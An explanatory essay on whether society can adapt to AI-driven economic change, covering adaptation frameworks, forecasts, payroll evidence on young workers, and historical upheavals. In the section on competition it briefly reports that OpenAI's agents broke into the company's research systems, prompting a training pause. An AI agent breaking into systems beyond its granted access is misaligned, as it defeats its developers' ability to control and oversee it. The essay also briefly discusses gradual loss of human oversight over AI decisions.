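# Can society adapt to rapid AI-driven change, and what would it take for everyone to benefit?

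## What would it mean for society to adapt to AI?

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) is the way laws, workplaces, welfare systems and political habits change as AI spreads. Many of these arrangements depend on human work. Most households live on wages, governments collect much of their revenue from those wages, and unemployment insurance assumes that people who lose a job will eventually find another. AI that could do most paid work would strain all of these arrangements, perhaps within a few years, and rebuilding a tax code or a pension system usually takes much longer.

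### How large a change

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) introduced this definition in 2016, but found that most readers took it to mean something much smaller. So Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and the two world wars. People still often use the word more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that even widespread surveillance, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, would fall far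 short of the 2016 definition.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Some economists also include physical work done by robots. AGI refers to an ability, whereas "transformative AI" refers to an effect, and one could arrive without the other. A system well short of AGI might transform an economy by doing a few crucial jobs, and an AGI might be too expensive for most employers to use. Definitions of AGI vary widely. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which it splits into ten domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on its scale, against 27% for the older GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists economic definitions, such as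 $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy.

As of December 2026, AI is very good at well-defined computer work and worse at work that requires judgment. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but they fail 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. METR's latest tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, show the same unevenness. Progress on automatically checkable tasks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. For *How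 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real office tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. How long this will last is disputed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

### Income and power

National income is divided into the *labor share*, which goes to people for their work, and the *capital share*, which goes to owners of assets such as buildings, machines and company stock. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers, and $65 goes to the staff and $35 to the owner, its labor share is 65%. A machine that makes good coffee without a barista could raise the café's income while leaving the staff with a smaller share and fewer dollars.

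Adapting to AI involves more than income, because people also hold power through what others need from them. The *balance of power* is how far each side can make the other take its interests into account. It exists between workers and owners, between citizens and governments, and between countries. For example, a cook who threatens to quit before a busy weekend gets a raise because the restaurant cannot open without a cook. A town council drops its plan to close the public swimming pool because an election is coming. A government angry about fishing rights settles the quarrel quietly because the other country supplies its natural gas.

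AI could change who needs whom in all these relationships. The cook has little bargaining power once the restaurant can buy a kitchen robot. It is harder to say whether voters or whole countries could lose bargaining power in a similar way, but that possibility is one reason why replacing lost wages might not be enough.

### From a capability to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce the harm that AI does. The first is to change the AI, by deciding which capabilities companies build and who gets access to them. The second, which the paper calls adaptation, is to take the AI and its spread as given and change society around it. The distinction is borrowed from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building flood defenses.

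They want more of the flood defenses because control over the AI itself tends to weaken over time. By one estimate, training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Safeguards inside a model are often cheap to remove, and they can also block legitimate uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it hinders medical students too. More recently, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, though some of those scores rest on only a few tests. If the gap is about right, a company that keeps a dangerous hacking skill to itself gives the rest of the world roughly half a year to prepare.

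Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which is email fraud that targets a particular person. A company develops a model that writes fluent, personal messages (development), and the model becomes widely available (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into confidential files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result (impact).

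Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. To *avoid* the harmful use, companies can make staff names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter attackers. To *defend* against the initial harm once the emails are sent, the manufacturer can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. To *remedy* the damage after a break-in, it can plant false documents among the real ones in advance, so that the buyer does not know which to trust. For ordinary people who lose money, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language version of the argument, suggests insurance or compensation.

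Adapting to AI is a continuing cycle in which people spot a risk, find and compare possible responses, put one into practice, check whether it worked, and start again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep doing this its *resilience*. They give the history of cars as an encouraging example, since pedestrian deaths in Britain rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. Society adapted much more slowly to smoking, and serious measures came decades after the harm was widely known. For AI the work has barely begun, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

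Some adaptation happens only after people get hurt. *Preparation* is deliberate adaptation before a change arrives. The planted documents are an example, and so is an unemployment fund that a government fills while most people still have jobs.

### Where the framework has to stretch

Bernardi and colleagues built their framework to address harmful uses of AI, and they say in a footnote that they leave aside the other half of adaptation, increasing the benefits. A definition that covers the economy has to include both. In this wider sense, adaptation covers changes in society that reduce the harm, or increase the benefit, from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

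Lost income fits only part of the chain. Another footnote in the paper mentions that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn, which would leave them better off, "at least financially". That compensation would be a remedy in the framework's sense, but the earlier stages of the chain fit less well. The "use" in this case is a firm buying software that does its bookkeeping, which is legal and makes the firm's products cheaper. There is no criminal to deter, and blocking the purchase would prevent the gain along with the harm. The loss comes from thousands of such purchases, most of them sensible. In the paper's closest example, boards, ministries and armies intend no harm but hand over one decision after another to AI because it seems to decide better or more cheaply, until people can no longer oversee the results.

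Loss of power is even harder to fit into this account of adaptation. A remedy needs somebody willing to carry it out, and governments compensate people partly because those people can vote, strike and sue. If the harm is that people lose this leverage, their compensation depends on the goodwill of those who still have some. Spear phishing doesn't raise this problem, because courts and insurers still function after the fraud.

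It is also unclear what successful adaptation would restore. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which builds on the work of Bernardi and colleagues, describes a tension between coping, which means preserving a system as it is, and transforming it. The arms manufacturer wants to go on as before, but a society in which wages no longer supported most people might be unable to go back, and would have to decide what it wanted instead.

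### OpenAI's case for a gradual transition

All this takes time, and in 2023 OpenAI made time the center of its public case for how to introduce AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". Its reasoning is roughly that nobody can plan well for a technology that does not exist yet, and most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so companies should release a series of systems, each somewhat more powerful than the last. This would let people see the benefits and the damage for themselves, give the economy time to adjust, let lawmakers write rules for something they can observe, and let the public work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". The blogger Scott Alexander, restating the case in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, wrote that it is easier to prepare when there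 are concrete AIs to think about.

OpenAI attached large caveats. It expected the last stages to go quickly even if the first ones went slowly, because AI might speed up AI research. It thought the leading developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments, if only to give society time to adapt. It also promised to change its plans if releasing models did more harm than good, for example by "accelerating an unsafe race".

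The argument is weakest on that last possibility. Early release makes the transition gradual only if each new model is a modest step and competitors do not hurry in response. OpenAI also earned its money by releasing models early, so it had reasons to like the conclusion apart from the argument itself. Release also doesn't seem to be enough to keep the public up to date. More than two years later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it "immense". I think most critics would still accept the core of the case, since hardly anyone argues that a sudden transition would be easier to live through.

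### Three positions

Much of the later debate is about whether the transition will be gradual enough. One position is that ordinary, gradual adjustment will suffice. Its proponents expect AI to behave like a "normal technology", a phrase OpenAI also uses, and to spread slowly enough for existing policy tools to work. Firms take years to reorganize, habits change slowly, and governments learn more from real problems than from imagined ones. This position can allow for a great deal of change, as long as the change is slow compared with the institutions that respond to it and early mistakes are reversible.

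Others hold that societies need to prepare deliberately, because if AI far more capable than people spreads at unprecedented speed, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm will start too late. OpenAI, describing this view, concedes that typical regulation might not do much in such a world, and says it is possible that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change". Delay can also make the task harder. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could cause political instability, which a government would find harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. However, a government that prepares early risks preparing for the wrong problems.

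The third position is that competition will prevent preparation, whether or not societies need it. A company that slows down loses customers to its rivals, and a country that slows down fears losing its military or economic lead, so each presses on even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and want an international organization that could slow the most advanced development so that society can keep up. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI meanwhile kept its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

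There is some evidence against the bleakest version of this view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while rivals were close behind, after its agents had broken into the company's research systems. But when it later restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Two weeks is also very short compared with the years that a new tax or welfare system takes. And a company can decide to pause on its own, while a government worried about its rivals believes it cannot act alone.

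## How fast is AI changing work so far?

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, AI has had little visible effect on how many Americans have jobs, though it may have made some entry-level jobs harder to get. Perhaps new technology always takes decades to spread through an economy, which would leave time to prepare for larger changes. But AI may only now be becoming good enough to replace people, in which case its effects so far are a poor basis for predicting the next four years.

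### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI-driven change will be slow. It divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products. In slides of the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using AI to make simple apps, and adaptation, when people change how they do things because the technology is available.

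AI models can improve faster than organizations can put them to use. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis needs a product that works with its patient records, a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover mistakes, and doctors who know when to overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields such as medicine, use lags decades behind capability. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, as a guide to economic effects. A high score on a law exam shows that the methods have improved, but answering exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

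In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and expected jobs to become radically different. Narayanan accepted that the framework could fail if AI soon caused a sudden break by speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement), but argued that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everybody out of work.

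AI development has sped up. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Lifland and colleagues. Adoption also looks fast when measured by the number of users. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that nearly half of American workers had used AI tools by 2025, and that Microsoft found AI was spreading faster than earlier general-purpose technologies.

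Change looks much slower when measured by tasks. AI could in theory help with 94% of the work in computer and math occupations, but actual use covered only 33%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*. The 33% is probably too low, since it includes only Claude. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a large gap between what models can do and what people use them for, but the first years of a fast change would also produce one.

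The exception for a sudden break makes the argument harder to test, because slow change would confirm it and fast change might only show that the exception applied. The claim about lab milestones is easier to test, since it would be wrong if a company announced an AI better than its best researchers and office employment collapsed within a year. Even some critics expect it to hold for a while. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, but calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

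An argument by the economist Philip Trammell, summarized by Windfall Trust, suggests that a slow start should not be very reassuring. Much work consists of a sequence of tasks, and automating some of them saves little labor until machines can do most of the sequence. Suppose a clerk handles insurance claims in ten steps and software takes over seven. Somebody still has to read the file, pass it to the software and check the result, so the office keeps most of its clerks. Once the software can do the remaining steps too, the office may need almost none. Automation would then come later than most economic models predict, but faster when it came, so several years of little change could precede either a gradual shift or a sudden one.

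### What the forecasters expect

In November 2026, some forecasters began to expect advances in AI capability much sooner. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, give 2027 as the date when AI will surpass the best human researchers, assuming developers do not deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

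They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from AI company employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's own detailed model gives February 2027 when restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration.

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the biggest influence on the forecasts was that one METR report. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the historical rate. The acceleration also surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of it happening by November was less than 4%. AI research may have changed abruptly, or the estimate may be too high.

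The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, and the sharp revision followed in November. The group's predictions have been respectable so far, but somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

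In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could, but Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak.

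Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well after 2027 but much earlier than Erdil's forecast in a 2025 interview with Patel, which put AGI about three decades away. Even so, a one-in-five chance within about two years is substantial. Both guests agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

### Ability is not employment

Most of these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and they are of little use for predicting how many people will lose their jobs, or when. If AI that could do all office work arrived in December 2027, most offices would still employ people in January. Employers would first have to buy it, learn to trust it and reorganize around it, and there might not be enough computing power for all of them at once.

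A model that passes difficult tests can't necessarily do a job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but still calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate white-collar work. In Patel's view, current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. An ordinary employee, by contrast, gets better at a job over the first six months, mostly without anybody planning it. Epoch AI's tests, in which none of six leading models met the standard for an office employee, fit this view.

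Much therefore depends on whether better AI would also shorten the delay in adoption. Adoption is slow partly because it takes a lot of work, such as connecting the AI to a hospital's old databases, writing the safety documentation and training the staff. An AI that outperformed top experts at virtually everything could do this work itself, and much faster. But adoption also requires people's permission. A licensing board meets on its own schedule, and a patient who wants a human doctor may go on wanting one. I don't know of any good estimate of how much of the usual delay comes from the work and how much from waiting for permission, although Narayanan's confidence and the forecasters' alarm both depend on it.

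### The evidence from payrolls

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. The latest version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could speed up or take over, then compared employment by age since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

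They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had an exposed job in November 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

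Companies seem to have created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by firing them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Base pay barely changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in these well-paid jobs.

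Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Most of what new graduates know comes from textbooks. If they are right, there could later be a shortage of people with practical knowledge, since people usually gain it in the junior jobs that companies are no longer filling.

For now, though, the shortfall is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

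### Studies that find less

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, looked for the same effect in *Labor market impacts of AI* using their own measure, "observed exposure". It combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for, and gives more weight to automated uses. Unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers. Hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds into exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% in relative terms, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe this as barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone into another field, and surveys often record job changes wrongly.

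Other researchers have found even less change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish government records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) compared how the mix of American occupations has changed since ChatGPT with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived, and found no clear break. These results only partly conflict with the payroll study, because an average over a whole occupation can easily hide a problem that affects only its youngest members, and both studies cover an earlier period, when models were weaker.

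Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their ADP sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Some of the missing junior jobs may also have moved to new, small companies, which the sample mostly leaves out. The survey data for 2025 and 2026 will show whether the national gap has grown as well.

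### What else could explain the gap

Other changes around 2022 could also explain weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology firms ended their heavy pandemic hiring. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

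| Difference between occupations taken into account | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work, from job postings | 15 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 |
| All three together | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates do not explain the gap well. Construction is very sensitive to them but hardly exposed to AI, and across all occupations, those more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. However, the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020, so it may not capture the effects of the 2022 rate rises very well. Overhiring in technology does not explain much of the gap either. The gap hardly changed when the economists excluded computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms.

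Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using job postings and online professional profiles, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data, and the link remained. They suspect that differences between the datasets explain the conflicting results.

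Education is the hardest factor to interpret, because controlling for it halves the gap, from 18 to 9. Young graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic, and exposed occupations may be suffering because they employ so many of them. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, then comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates removes part of the effect being measured. The data don't show which explanation is right, so it seems fairest to treat 9 and 18 as two ends of a range.

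Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, and most of that reversal happened before ChatGPT was released. A return to normal doesn't explain the rest, because the occupations were back to normal in late 2022 and kept declining for more than three years. AI probably explains some of this later decline. It is still unclear whether it explains most of it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

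### The figures from autumn 2026

The newest official US job figures are weak, but they don't look much like the result of mass automation. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Revised figures show they added 3,000 in September and 144,000 in October (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026), so the average for the autumn was a gain of 47,000 a month. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%.

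Economists disagreed about the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everybody who wants a job has one and employers have run out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas saw a "new normal" of slow job growth, with rising productivity compensating. Of the three descriptions, only Husby's would fit an economy starting to use AI in earnest, but it would also fit one where productivity was rising for other reasons.

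CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation rather than AI. The pattern across industries also suggests that AI played little part. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, 31,000, though chatbots can't do physical work such as serving food. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by enormous investment in AI.

The unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, but mainly because people left the labor force, which Rainey notes has shrunk by a million in a year. Retirement, lower immigration and discouragement can all shrink the labor force. Whatever the cause, the unemployment rate can miss the kind of harm seen in the payroll data, because a graduate who cannot find a first job, gives up and goes back to college does not count as unemployed. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless proposes using the unemployment rate as the main trigger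 for stronger support, while also monitoring wages and labor force participation.

### Who could change jobs

Workers who are highly exposed to AI may still be well placed to cope with it. The most exposed workers are more likely to be older, female, well educated and well paid, according to Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026). Educated, well-paid people often have savings and other options. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) assessed workers' ability to cope by combining data on savings, age, how well their skills transfer to other work, and the number of local jobs. The data covered 356 occupations, which account for about 96% of American workers.

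Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt. A software developer in a large city, for example, may lose a job to AI but can live on savings for a while and has many employers nearby. But about 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the total, are in occupations that combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt. Many of them are clerks and administrative staff.

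This makes moderate job losses look more manageable and shows governments where to start. I would be careful about drawing further conclusions. The scores are for occupations, and a developer with debts and a sick parent has fewer options than the average developer. More importantly, a skill that transfers to another job only helps if AI has not reached that job too. A developer's prospects are also good only as long as few other developers are looking for work.

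### How much time is left

If the payroll trend continued, most workers would have plenty of time to adapt. The gap for young people in exposed jobs has grown by about four percentage points in a year, and older workers have hardly been affected. Governments could respond to a change of that size by helping graduates find first jobs and clerks find new ones, and they would have years to learn what works.

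But the trend comes from models that could not do most jobs, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once they can. Estimating that requires combining the capability forecasts with a guess about adoption. If AI able to do all office work arrived around 2028 and companies took only two or three years to adopt it widely, large job losses could begin by about 2030. If it arrived around 2040 and adoption took another decade or two, most people now in mid-career would retire first. These dates are rough estimates, and the early one holds only if the shortest forecasts are right and adoption is unusually fast.

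I would put the chance of the early case at 10% or more, since even Erdil gives a 20% chance of the capability by 2029. A government would have about three years to get ready, and would have to start while unemployment was still close to 4%.

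## How well did societies adapt to earlier economic upheavals?

Earlier societies usually took decades to adapt to large economic changes, so three years would be very little time. Many of the people who lost the most never recovered. British wages may have lagged behind output for sixty years during the industrial revolution. American factory towns needed more than a decade to replace the jobs they lost to Chinese imports after 2000. Governments acted faster in the 1930s and 1940s, but only after a depression and a world war.

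### Britain's industrial revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused factory owners of growing rich on their workers' misery. The pause ended around the time Engels was writing. In the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

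Allen argues that the new technology greatly increased the demand for capital. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the middle of the 19th, and capital's share of national income doubled to more than 40%. Owners reinvested much of this profit. In his account, wages had lagged behind productivity but began to rise with it once owners had built enough factories and machines to make full use of the technology.

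Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages was much smaller. Newer national accounts put the growth in output per worker at 38%, and Allen's own price index puts real wage growth at 18%. Crafts also disputes that the labor share fell. The price of cotton cloth was falling quickly, so a mill owner had to sell more cloth to pay the same wage, even if that wage bought no more bread. Workers could therefore receive a steady share of what the country produced while their standard of living hardly improved. Crafts estimates that the labor share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

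The wage figures are uncertain because historians usually know what a laborer earned in a day but not how many days the laborer worked, and many assume 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that earlier income estimates were too low for the industrial revolution. They also estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during industrialization, so people earned some of the extra income by giving up free time.

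| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Growth |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer figures used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein's index, quoted by Allen | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 47% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage estimates. Even Clark's implies growth of only about 0.6% a year, so nobody in this debate thinks workers quickly became much better off. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, blame rapid population growth for the stagnant wages, so machines may not have been the main reason. Crafts calculates that under earlier economic conditions, population growth this fast would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820, so the new technology may have prevented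 a fall in wages.

There is less doubt that some groups lost badly. Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nearly all were women, who fitted spinning around farm work and other jobs. By 1830, machines had made spinning more than a hundred times as productive. The new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population even in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

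Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used a government survey of parishes from the early 1830s. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and another 14% reported none. Some parishes, unprompted, blamed the loss of spinning. The survey can't show how many spinners never found other work, and population growth probably made the shortage worse. Still, about sixty years after spinning machines arrived, much of the country had not replaced the lost work.

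Hand-loom weavers, who turned yarn into cloth, at first prospered from the mechanization of spinning. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how demand for weavers soared after factories began producing cheap yarn in the 1780s. Then power looms spread, and the weavers' "golden age" ended in poverty and unemployment. Economists would call the spinning machines *complements* to weavers, because they made weavers more valuable, and the power looms *substitutes*, because they made weavers less needed. Someone whose pay is rising because of AI today could likewise be replaced by a later form of it.

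The public response was slow and often hostile. Workers smashed spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet called for a tax on them, perhaps the first proposal to tax automation. In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death. Local poor relief kept people fed, but Allen notes that it also paid men to stay in the countryside, which slowed migration to the towns. Votes for most working men and effective limits on factory hours came decades after the first machines.

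### Chinese imports after 2000

China's share of world manufacturing exports grew from 3% in 1991 to almost 18% in 2015, with the fastest growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists had mostly expected any harm to American workers to be thinly spread, because they thought that workers at a closed furniture factory in North Carolina, for example, would move to other industries or cities.

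Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested this in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) by comparing 722 local labor markets, the areas within which people commute to work. To measure an area's exposure, they took the growth in Chinese imports in each industry as a percentage of the American market, weighted it by the industry's share of local jobs, and added up the results. Suppose 10% of a town's workers make furniture and 5% make textiles, and Chinese imports grow by 20% of the furniture market and 30% of the textile market. The town's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 percentage points, which would put it well inside the most exposed tenth of the country.

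Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything, which would make the comparison misleading. The economists therefore used only the part of import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries. If Chinese furniture was also selling better in Germany and Japan, the cause was probably in China. They also allowed for differences between areas in education, age and exposure to automation.

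Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effects were still visible in 2019. It had reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. Other local employers took on few of these people, and about 86% of the loss carried through to the overall employment rate. Few people moved away except immigrants and people aged 25 to 39. Government payments replaced little of the lost income.

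Areas with few college graduates, or with only a few industries, did worst. By contrast, a surge of Japanese imports between 1975 and 1985 had no detectable effect on local employment rates. The areas that faced competition from Japan and its neighbors in those years were richer and better educated, which may be why they coped.

A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers as well as places. It found that the exposed areas had more than replaced their lost jobs by 2019, mostly in services such as restaurants, shops, schools and medical care. Young people and immigrants filled many of the new jobs. But the former factory workers did not, on average, recover. Many stopped working or took worse-paid jobs, and they were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move to another area.

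Comparing places can't, on its own, show how many jobs the whole country gained or lost. If Hickory, North Carolina, loses 1,000 jobs and Houston gains 1,000 because imported parts are cheaper, the comparison shows that Hickory did worse, but not that the national total stayed the same. Estimates of the national loss, such as the 2.4 million jobs by 2011 in MIT's *David Autor on the long afterlife of the "China shock"*, therefore need further assumptions. Feenstra and colleagues found that growth in service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs nationwide. Most trade models also suggest that the country as a whole gained slightly, because goods became cheaper.

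Autor and colleagues accept that there was probably an overall gain. But they calculate that average real incomes fell in a substantial number of areas, even with generous estimates of what consumers saved. Statisticians raised a different problem. Areas with similar industries suffer the same shocks, so the 722 areas provide much less independent evidence than 722 unrelated areas would. Corrections for this have not changed the main conclusions.

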